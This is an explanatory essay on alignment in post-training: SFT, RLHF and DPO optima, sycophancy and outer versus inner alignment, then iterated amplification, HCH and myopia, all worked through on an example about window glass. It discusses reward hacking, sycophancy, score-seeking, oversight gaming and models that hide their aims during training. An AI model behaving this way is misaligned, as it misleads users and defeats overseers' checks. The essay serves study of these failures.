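# Training signals for human-endorsed behaviour: does the learned model pursue the intended target?

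## What is a training signal, and how can a model miss its target?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), which gives it a wide command of language and facts but no consistent way of responding to the person who types a question. They then train it further to behave as people would endorse, which includes answering the question, getting the facts right and admitting mistakes. This later stage, post-training, depends on a training signal, which is the information that determines which outputs training makes more likely. The signal may be an example answer, a person's choice between two answers, or a score from a program that runs tests.

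No training signal captures everything the developers want. A model can do very well on the signal yet learn to pursue a goal other than the one they intended, and the difference may go unnoticed until people use the model in situations that training did not cover. Much of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, concerns this difference.

### How training changes a model's answers

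A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program picks a token, appends it and repeats. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps. For an answer to a prompt this gives:

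p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model amounts to a table, far too large to write down, that gives the probability of each possible answer to each possible prompt. Researchers call this table a policy. The base policy for a training step is the model just before that step.

Suppose a user writes, "Old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows. Can you confirm that?" The claim is false; the unevenness comes from the way glassmakers once made the panes. Pretraining data contains many copies of both the myth and its refutation, so a model fresh from pretraining might put 55% of its probability on answers that agree and 45% on answers that correct the user. During training, an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of a favoured answer, which lowers the total probability of the others. The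 same parameters produce the answers to every other prompt, so each adjustment also changes how the model responds to questions that no trainer has looked at. Training relies on this spillover because nobody can write an answer to every question. But since trainers haven't checked the model's answers to those other questions, good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

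### Three kinds of signal

The simplest signal is an example answer. In supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to give those answers high probability. For the window question, the example might begin "No, that is a common misconception" and then explain old glassmaking. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his post-training course that the training software usually ignores errors in predicting the user's words and counts only errors in predicting the assistant's, so the model learns how to respond rather than how to ask.

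According to Lambert, soon after the release of ChatGPT, developers could produce a leading model by training it to imitate about ten thousand good human-written examples. Developers now rely mainly on answers that other models write. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for instance, NVIDIA regenerated its mathematics and science answers with the Chinese model Kimi K3. A model described as imitating people is therefore often imitating another model that earlier human feedback had already shaped.

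Good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone have no single correct example. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, which makes human comparisons attractive as a signal. In their example from a public dataset, somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The dataset records this preference but not whether the person liked the answer's accuracy, caution or length.

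Developers turn many such choices into a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and fit a small component that yields a single number, r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the correction of the glass myth has a score of 3 and the agreeing answer a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the correction 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Scores of 103 and 101 would fit equally well because only the difference counts, so developers cannot tell from comparisons alone whether both answers were poor. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation and the learned reward as a proxy,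 which correlates with what the developers want in training but may not do so elsewhere.

The reward model is then used in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

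Automated graders supply the remaining kind of signal. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the result with a known solution or run a set of tests. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model judge whether the answer meets each one before combining the verdicts into a score. A rubric for the window question might require that the answer call the claim false, explain the unevenness and stay courteous. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge, and adds that even a reliable check of correctness does not settle what else to reward, such as style or length. "Grader" here means whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a reward model, a set of tests or another language model.

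Imitation trains a model on example answers that already exist, while reward training uses a grader to judge answers the model writes itself. The grader may give its highest score to an answer that no person would have written, whether that answer is good or bad.

### The standard sequence

Researchers commonly trace RLHF to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The three-stage version for language models became standard after Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then collect comparisons between the model's outputs and train a reward model. Finally they run reinforcement learning against that reward model, with a penalty for straying, so that the training objective is to maximise

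average reward − τ × KL(new policy, fine-tuned policy)

The KL divergence measures the distance between two policies. It is zero when they assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, and τ sets the weight of the penalty on this distance. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

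In 2026 developers still use these parts, but in longer and more varied sequences. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning with checkable answers, then a stage for software engineering, then RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. The Chinese company DeepSeek departed further from the original recipe in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It fine-tuned separate specialist models, then trained each by reinforcement learning, using rules and test cases for tasks that software can check. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with the model in training, which judged answers against rubrics. DeepSeek trained the model to judge as well as to answer, with a small amount of human annotation. In the last stage, it merged more than ten specialists into one model by training that model to imitate them. The merged model wrote answers,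 and training moved its probabilities towards those of the specialists.

Some training signals still come directly from human judgement. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers to choose between answers, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning. But much of what people want now reaches a model indirectly, through a rubric or a model that acts as judge.

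Such training can have large effects on tasks it did not include. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the finished NVIDIA model on one set of tasks at a time, without further example answers or a KL penalty. Training on single-message requests raised the score on a test of longer conversations by 8.3 points. This is welcome when skill at following instructions carries over, but an unwanted aim could carry over in the same way.

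### Target, signal and learned goal

The intended target is what the developers want the model to aim at. In the window example, they want the user to learn the truth about old glass. The training signal measures something easier to observe, such as whether labellers prefer the answer. What the trained model learns to pursue may differ from both.

Outer alignment means that the training signal matches the target, so a model that did perfectly on the training objective would be trying to do what people want. The model that training produces may still have learned a different goal, and inner alignment means that it is in fact pursuing the training objective.

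Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recount an example of the outer gap. Human supervisors, watching through a camera, rewarded a simulated robot for grabbing a ball with its claw. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. This worked because the supervisors' signal measured only how the grasp looked. Getting a high score in such an unintended way is called reward hacking. The characteristic failure on the inner side is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from incompetence, where the model stops performing well in unfamiliar conditions.

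Either gap can produce the same bad answer. Suppose a model agrees with a user who wrongly says that glass flows. The labellers may have rewarded agreement, or they may have rewarded corrections every time while the model learned some shortcut that happened to produce corrections on the questions they used. Better ratings would help in the first case but do little in the second, which calls for more varied questions.

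The two failures can also cancel, so that a model is better because it falls short of the training objective. Alex Mallen's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without some of the reward hacking that their graders would have scored highly, because they never tried it in training.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as whatever favours actions that an AI model predicts will lead to some result. Saying that a model "pursues" a result in this sense summarises how its outputs depend on its inputs and helps to predict those outputs. It need not imply anything like human desire, or that any part of the network looks like a motive.

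### One answer, four possible models

Suppose that everyone who trained the model knew the facts about old glass. Labellers wrote corrections and preferred them to other responses, and the rubric required them. The trained model politely tells the user that the claim is false. At least four different models would give this answer.

One model tries to inform the user. It corrects the claim because the claim is false and the user would otherwise go on believing it. Another predicts what a human labeller would write and writes that. A third seeks a high score, so it bases its answer on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which here is accuracy. The last has no such broad aim and follows surface habits from training. One such habit is to write "common misconception" when a message makes a surprising claim about an everyday material and then asks for confirmation.

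They begin to diverge when circumstances change in any of three ways. The user may repeat an error that labellers and graders share. The person who made the false claim may also rate the answer, and plainly want agreement. Or the claim may be true but sound like a myth, such as the claim that pitch, which shatters under a hammer, flows slowly at room temperature.

| Model | Labellers and graders share the user's error | The user rates the answer and wants agreement | The claim about pitch, which is true |
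|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to inform the user | Corrects it, if the model knows better | Corrects it | Confirms it |
| Predicts what a labeller would write | Confirms it | Corrects it, if labellers would | Confirms it, if labellers know the fact |
| Seeks a high score | Confirms it | Confirms it | Confirms it, if the grader knows the fact |
| Follows surface habits | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | May "correct" it |

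The middle case is sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's stated or implied view when that view is false or unsound. Of the three cases, only this one clearly separates the labeller-predictor from the score-seeker, so a developer who tested only for shared errors could not tell them apart. The four models would not have tied if training had contained such errors, because the model that tries to inform would have scored lower than the score-seeker wherever a grader believed the myth.

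Real models may well be mixtures, and the score-seeker is hard to predict once nobody is grading. It might keep behaving as though a grader could be present. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI looks for this in the model's written reasoning. Its presence shows that the model can draw on beliefs about grading, but does not show that they affect its answer. OpenAI reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on those beliefs in a way that undermines the test.

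The motive matters more as models grow more capable. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a sequel to Mallen's essay, contrasts a competent reward-seeker with a model that has learned a bundle of habits fitted to the training tasks. Both may tamper with the same tests in training, but the reward-seeker has reason to adopt new ways of getting its score as they appear, while the other model is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy well.

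Counting how often a model gives way to users shows where in training the behaviour arises, but not which of these it is. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints in 30 families, from pretraining to release. They wrote a verdict on a short moral story into the model's side of the conversation, had the user voice an opinion, and measured how much more the model's verdict shifted than after a neutral remark. In most families, models already yielded to users before post-training. In one, OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage and by 0.59 soon after instruction-style text entered the data. Post-training then increased average yielding in some families and reduced it in others.

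Their measure counts a reversal whether the planted verdict was right or wrong, so it reflects how readily a model gives way more than whether it ends up saying something false. The results are still evidence against the common view that rewards for agreement create the whole problem, because the base policy often has the tendency already. Huang and Cai found that post-training does determine which questions a model gives way on. They tried to predict those questions for one released model, Tülu-3 8B, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already revealed. Using the model's own checkpoint from the preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling that other developers had trained from the same base removed 19%.

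## What would a model do if it fitted each signal perfectly?

Suppose that the developers have unlimited data, the model can represent any set of probabilities, and the optimiser always finds the best ones. Any fault in the model's answers then comes from the signal, so this idealisation isolates the question of outer alignment.

Answers to the earlier question about old window panes can be grouped into tactful corrections, blunt corrections and agreement that glass flows. Suppose that 70% of the example answers corrected the user tactfully, 20% did so bluntly, and 10% agreed with the user because a few of the people writing them believed the myth.

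### Perfect imitation

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π(y) over the demonstrators' answers, where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. If p(y) is the share of demonstrations that give answer y, then

cross-entropy = −Σ p(y) log π(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The entropy H(p) measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are and does not depend on the model. The other term, the KL divergence Σ p(y) log(p(y)/π(y)), reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the demonstrators exactly, as the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains. A perfect imitator corrects tactfully 70% of the time, corrects bluntly 20% and agrees 10%.

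A model that behaves better than the demonstrators does worse on this measure. The exact copy has a cross-entropy of 0.80, compared with 1.14 for a model that corrects tactfully 95% of the time, corrects bluntly 4% and agrees only 1%. Training would therefore push the better model back towards agreeing with the myth more often. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example: developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

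Developers could remove the error here by having the finished model give only its most likely answer. But if most demonstrators share a misconception, the model would then give the wrong answer every time.

### From comparisons to scores

Using the Bradley–Terry formula, developers fit a reward model's scores to people's choices by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

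With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict each choice as often as people make it. The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Suppose that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a tactful correction 62% of the time, and a tactful correction to a blunt one 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.5 and 1.0, so scores of 1.5 for the agreeing answer, 1.0 for the tactful correction and 0 for the blunt one fit both comparisons. These scores also imply that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the blunt correction 82% of the time. If the real figure were different, no set of scores would fit all three comparisons.

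These scores are averages over all raters. The 62% could mean that each rater chooses agreement 62% of the time, or that 62% of raters always want agreement and the rest always want the correction. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences can bias the scores. Such differences are common. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

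### Perfect reward training

If developers rewarded the model without penalising it for moving away from the base policy, the policy with the highest expected reward would always give the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. If the top-scoring answer were that glass flows, the model would tell every user so. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, partly because the spread of a model's answers carries information about its uncertainty.

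The penalty changes the optimum. Write π0 for the base policy, here the perfect imitator, and β for the optimisation pressure, which is 1/τ in the earlier notation. (Many papers use β for the penalty weight itself, so a large β there means weak pressure.) For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π0)

Multiplying by β and writing out the divergence collects everything into one sum:

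−Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π0(y) · e^(βr(y))) ]

The products π0(y) · e^(βr(y)) do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy, π*, and the objective becomes log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that π equals

π*(y) = π0(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Each answer's probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding 100 to every score would multiply every product and Z by the same amount, leaving the probabilities unchanged, so it does not matter that comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

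At β = 1 the products for the window question are 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90 for tactful correction, 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for blunt correction and 0.1 × 4.48 = 0.45 for agreement. They total 2.55, and 0.45 is 17.6% of that. Stronger pressure gives the other columns:

| Answer | Raters' average score | Imitation | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects tactfully | 1.0 | 70% | 74.6% | 48.5% | 4.5% |
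| Corrects bluntly | 0 | 20% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Agrees | 1.5 | 10% | 17.6% | 51.2% | 95.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.48 |

Light optimisation pressure does some good by making tactful corrections more common, since raters dislike bluntness. But the total share of answers that correct the user, whether tactfully or bluntly, falls from 90% to 82%. As the pressure rises, the average reward keeps improving, and the model comes to agree with the user in more than 95% of answers, even though only 62% of raters prefer agreement.

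GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, express the change as a ratio between two answers:

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π0(A)/π0(B)) + β(r(A) − r(B))

The base policy favours tactful correction over agreement by seven to one, and the raters favour agreement by 0.5. Agreement overtakes tactful correction when 0.5β exceeds log 7, at a β of about 3.9. In practice, β can be far higher. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which gives a β of 1,000. If two answers start out equally likely, a lead of 0.1 in reward then makes one more than 10^43 times likelier than the other at the optimum. A real training run may stop long before it reaches that point.

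A model trained by imitation therefore copies its demonstrators' faults, while optimisation magnifies those of the raters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) stress that optimisation does not create the bias in the reward. They prove that agreement with false beliefs rises only when agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than corrections.

Optimisation can also remove the demonstrators' faults. If the raters knew the facts and scored either kind of correction 1 and agreement 0, agreement would fall from 10% to 0.2% at β = 4, whereas perfect imitation of these demonstrators would leave it at 10%. The ratio of tactful to blunt corrections would stay at seven to two at any value of β, because giving both the same score does not change their relative proportions in the base policy.

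Errors in the reward model are most dangerous on answers that the base policy almost never gives. Suppose the reward model mistakenly assigns a score of 5 to a strange answer that the base policy gives one time in a billion. At β = 1 the answer remains negligible, and at β = 4 it accounts for 0.6% of outputs. At β = 10 the ideal policy gives almost nothing else, even though the raters may never have seen such an answer.

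### The two directions of KL divergence

Imitation and reward training both minimise a KL divergence between the model π and a target distribution, but in opposite directions. Imitation minimises the forward divergence from the demonstrators' distribution p, KL(p ‖ π), which averages over the demonstrators' answers, while reward training minimises the reverse divergence from its target π*, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the model's own answers.

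Suppose the target in both directions is the demonstrators' 70/20/10, and a model never agrees but keeps the two corrections in proportion, at about 78% and 22%. The forward divergence is infinite because demonstrators sometimes give an answer that the model gives no probability. The reverse divergence is only 0.105 because it averages only over answers the model gives. A model that cannot match its target exactly therefore does best in the forward direction by spreading its probability over all the target's answers, including some between the target's peaks. In the reverse direction, it can do well by concentrating its probability on one peak. Zeng and colleagues use the standard names for these tendencies, mode covering and mode seeking.

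The concentration in the table comes from the target π* itself, which narrows as β grows, rather than from the choice of divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the two divergences lead to different results only when the model can't fit its target. A flexible enough model can bring either divergence to zero.

Reversing the penalty does not prevent it either. If KL(π0 ‖ π) replaces KL(π ‖ π0), the ideal policy in their analysis becomes π0(y) / (β(Λ − r(y))), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the window example, agreement would rise to 20%, 64% and 85% at the same three values of β.

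### The same ideal without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) by running the formula for the ideal policy backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + (1/β) log Z

Z is too costly to compute for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves an expression with no reward in it:

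P(people prefer A to B) = σ( (1/β) [ log(π(A)/π0(A)) − log(π(B)/π0(B)) ] )

Developers then adjust the policy π directly until these predictions fit the recorded choices. This fit can be checked in the table, where at β = 1 agreement grew by a factor of 1.757 and tactful correction by 1.066. The logarithms of those factors differ by 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 62%, which is how often raters preferred agreement. A perfect DPO fit therefore gives the same policy as perfect RLHF and has the same faults.

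*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO do equally well when both the policy and the reward model are flexible enough to represent the truth. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

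Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small example in which DPO does harm because the model can represent only some policies. Three answers start out equally likely, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model's single parameter can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Most comparisons in the data are between the first answer and the third. DPO fits them by raising the probability of the first answer, which lowers that of the second, the best of the three. The average reward ends up below that of the base policy, even with unlimited data that faithfully reflects the true rewards.

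The data must also cover the answers the model might give. Suppose no rater saw an answer that agreed about the glass. The recorded choices would determine only the ratio of tactful to blunt corrections, so a policy that agreed 99% of the time would fit them as well as one that agreed 1% of the time. In RLHF, the model generates answers during training, and the KL penalty applies to whatever it generates. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs full coverage to reach the optimum, while RLHF can reach it with less. They also prove that a DPO policy can end up infinitely far from the base policy in reverse KL, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

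RLHF gets this advantage only by relying on the reward model's predictions about answers that no person compared. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as one between real human judgements of a fixed set of answers and predicted judgements of the model's current answers.

A perfect fit can also overfit a small dataset. If only three people compared two answers and all chose the same one, the observed odds are infinite, and a perfect DPO fit drives the rejected answer's probability to zero at any β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports a related observation by Azar and colleagues that a separately learned reward model limits such overfitting in practice, and that DPO, which lacks one, may converge on a single answer.

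*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for one more condition, that the ideal RLHF policy must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The window example violates this condition at β = 1, where raters prefer agreement but the ideal policy still corrects tactfully far more often. Yet the check above recovered exactly that policy from the DPO formula, and the proof by Shi and colleagues does not use the condition. The paper's argument does show that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the model has come to favour the preferred answer. Ideal RLHF does not guarantee this either, and in this example most answers are correct only because the policy does not favour the answer raters prefer.

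### Outputs and motives

These calculations give the probability of each answer but not the reason the model gives it. Korbak and colleagues note that developers can also approach a target policy by filtering a model's outputs instead of training it. At β = 1, a program could draw answers from the perfect imitator, keep every one that agrees, along with 61% of the tactful corrections and 22% of the blunt ones, and draw again after each discard. Its outputs would match the β = 1 column exactly, without any change to the imitator's parameters. A model that worked out what raters like and aimed for it could produce the same percentages.

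The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, so the ideal policy for the question about glass implies nothing about how the model would answer a question that no rater has graded.

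## Is it safer to copy the answers people would endorse than to maximise their approval?

Example answers and ratings both depend on people's abilities, so neither is much use on a task too hard for people to do or judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of designing a city's transit system. A person's judgement of a design may be far from the best possible, and waiting ten years to see how the trains run is too slow for training. Their proposal, iterated amplification, lets people consult the model being trained while they produce its training signal.

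People can use this help to write better answers for the model to copy, or to judge the model's own answers more carefully. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that copying is safer because we know what perfect copying would produce.

### A person with a model's help

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses M for the model and Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with access to M. Suppose a user asks the earlier question about old window panes, and the person answering is one of the 10% who believe the myth. On her own, she would agree with the user. With M, she might ask how glassmakers made panes, whether the thick edge is always at the bottom, and how fast glass flows at room temperature. If M answers these narrower questions correctly, she learns that panes left the workshop uneven, that some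 have their thick edge at the top, and that any flow is far too slow to see, so she corrects the user.

In imitative amplification, developers train a model M to copy the answers of Amp(M), a person who can consult M. The person then has a better assistant, so her answers improve, and the developers train M on the improved answers. In approval-based amplification, M proposes an answer and the person consults M to judge how good it is. Training then makes M more likely to give the answers that get the most approval.

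Christiano and colleagues compare their cycle to the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go. AlphaZero searches ahead with the help of a neural network, and the network learns to predict what the search finds. The rules of the game determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside check. What counts as a good answer depends only on how people divide a question and combine the answers to its parts.

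### Why copying tends towards a tree of people

Call the untrained model M0 and the versions after each round of training M1, M2 and so on. If every round copies perfectly, then

M1 answers like a person consulting M0

M2 answers like a person consulting M1, which is a person consulting people who consult M0

M3 answers like a person consulting M2, which adds another layer of people

Each person may ask several questions, and each question starts a new branch. If each person asks three questions, ten rounds give a tree of 29,524 people, with the untrained model, M0, only at the bottom. Further rounds push M0 further down, and in the limit the tree consists entirely of people. Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he offered it as a precise way to specify what a person would conclude on careful reflection.

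HCH is a fixed point of the amplification step. If M already gives HCH's answers, a person consulting M gives HCH's answers too, so training M to copy her changes nothing. The finished model learns to give the final answer directly, so it doesn't need to work through the tree. Hubinger notes that matching HCH exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

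### Why approval leads to a different tree

The two methods differ in what each new version of the model does with the person's help:

Imitation: the new model gives the answer that a person consulting the old model would give.

Approval: the new model gives the answer that a person consulting the old model would approve of most.

When models are trained to maximise approval, M3 gives the answer that a person consulting M2 would most approve of. When that person asks M2 for help, M2 gives the reply that a person consulting M1 would most approve of, and so on down to the oldest model. The limit of this process still includes people, but each person is separated from the next by a model that has searched for what the next person would like to read.

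Suppose the newest model learns that people approve of an answer that agrees with the claim about glass and adds a confident paragraph on viscosity. A careful judge asks the previous model whether the paragraph is right. That model also chooses replies for approval, so it gives her the reply an earlier judge would have rated highest, which may reassure her even if the paragraph is wrong. In HCH, she would instead get another person's attempt at the question.

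To guarantee that HCH is safe, a developer has to work out how people behave when they consult one another. For the approval tree, she also has to work out what an unlimited search would find at every level, where each model maximises the approval of a different judge with a different assistant. Hubinger thinks this second guarantee would be very hard to produce, particularly because people already routinely game one another's approval.

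The approval tree could still be safe if every judge, with her assistant's help, would not be fooled by anything the next model might offer. Approval would then track quality at each level, and each new model would become a trustworthy assistant for the next judge. But if the search finds a persuasive falsehood at one level, the judges above it rely on an assistant they should not trust.

### Judging a signal by its best possible model

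Hubinger calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that does perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes, which a tree of people would make.

Hubinger judges an objective by what happens at its optimum, even though no developer reaches it, because of Goodhart's law. This is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it hard, as happened with the raters' scores in the window example. More capable models and longer training mean harder optimisation. If an objective is safe at its optimum, that eventually moves models towards safety. Hubinger grants that such an objective can still fail before models reach the optimum. For instance, a model may settle on a proxy or behave well only to get through training.

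Hubinger finds it no easier to vouch for debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person chooses the winner. Debate is meant to make human approval a more reliable signal, since each copy has a reason to expose tricks that the judge would miss. A copy may also lead the judge to an error so deep in a tree of questions that amplification would never have trained on it. Hubinger replies that a false answer can be harder to attack than the truth, or can simply sound better. His more basic objection is that nobody knows what perfect play would look like when superhuman debaters may say anything to a human judge.

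Developers might hope to keep approval and still arrive at HCH by having the person write her own answer first, then rate the model's answer by how close it is to hers. Her own answer would get the best possible score, so Hubinger accepts that the limit could again be HCH. He doubts that this would work, because she still reads the model's answer before rating it. For example, she might write that glass does not flow, then read a fluent paragraph about viscosity and decide that it is more or less what she meant. Measuring the distance between the two texts automatically avoids this problem, because the score no longer depends on her judgement after reading the model's answer.

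### Choosing an answer without regard to its effects

Copying HCH perfectly does little to make a model safe if the model copies for some further purpose and stops when that purpose changes. Hubinger therefore wants the model to be myopic, meaning it chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, rather than by the output's consequences.

The difference matters because a model in amplification influences the person it has to copy. If it gives her simple and rather unhelpful replies, her own answers become simpler and easier for the model to predict in later rounds. A model that optimised for future prediction accuracy would have an incentive to do this, but a myopic model would not, because making later answers easier to predict does not bring its present answer closer to its target.

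Myopia would also rule out the failure that worries Hubinger most, in which a model hides its aims during training so that it can act on them later, because a myopic model doesn't choose its present outputs for their later results. He hopes that people can check for myopia more easily than they can detect deception. The checker would be Amp(M), a person with the model's help and tools for examining its internal workings. Developers could run the check at intervals or build it into the training objective. Building it into the objective might steer a model away from deception from the start, but it might also produce a model that passes the check without being myopic.

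Hubinger considers approval, like copying, fully compatible with a myopic model, because approval of a single answer applies to that answer alone, even if the person giving it thinks about long-term effects. But a myopic model that seeks approval still gains by fooling the reader, since a successful deception raises that answer's score. A myopic model that copies a person gains from a deception only if the person would have written it too.

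### The same answers from a harmful model

A reader named Ofer objected that no training objective based only on outputs meets Hubinger's definition. For any model that answers perfectly, there could be another that hacks the operating system and then gives exactly the same answers. Both models would score perfectly, even though nobody would want the second one.

Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can act as part of its output, which makes the hack a different output. This preserves the definition, but a loss that compares two pieces of text does not measure those other channels. The objection applies equally to maximising approval, so it weakens the claim that copying is safe at the optimum but not the claim that copying is the safer of the two.

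In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter address the related fear that a subroutine inside an advanced imitator might be dangerous. They argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary.

### What if the people search for approved answers?

William Saunders (2019, posting as William_S) had already argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the two methods produce much the same result. Suppose the person in Amp(M) generates many possible answers, asks the model to rate each one, and gives the best. With unlimited computation, a model that copies her ends up giving the highest-rated answer, as would a model trained on the ratings.

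In the window example, this takes little searching. Suppose the person requests twenty drafts from a model that agrees with the myth 10% of the time, and keeps the one the earlier raters would score highest. Those raters preferred agreement, so her answer agrees with the myth whenever at least one draft does, which happens 88% of the time. A model that copies her perfectly also agrees 88% of the time, even though its training used no reward.

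Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that if the person limits their search for safety, the copy should do the same. The researcher Rohin Shah thought that what Saunders called imitation was a form of reinforcement learning. In imitation, developers would train on the answers that the amplified person actually gives. Saunders responded that people are free to search unless told not to. Before anyone can forbid it without making the system useless, they must work out what a safe, limited search looks like.

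Hubinger's answer is to instruct the people being copied, for instance by telling them not to run arbitrary programs. Approval-based training always involves a search for approved answers, while imitation involves one only when the people being copied search. Instructions can therefore limit the search in imitation, but only for problems that people can solve while following them. Saunders later took much the same position, saying he would use imitation wherever people can break a problem down without searching, and approval only where they cannot. He also pointed out that developers can restrict approval-based methods, for example by discarding every answer outside a class they consider safe.

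### When the person outgrows the model

Amplification makes the person more capable, and she may eventually give answers that the model cannot reproduce. According to a reader who had corresponded with him, Christiano saw this as a big problem for imitation. If the model cannot match her answers, what it learns depends on which imperfect copies training counts as close.

*Against mimicry*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, illustrates a problem with imitation using a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does, so by most natural measures of similarity, it imitates the person best by knocking them over every time.

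The KL divergences introduced earlier confirm this. If the robot always fails, the reverse divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If it ever stacks slowly, this divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The forward divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot cannot stack in three seconds. If it had a tiny chance of doing so, the forward divergence would be finite, but the best policy would still put all the remaining probability on failure. The developers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which never happens in the demonstrations.

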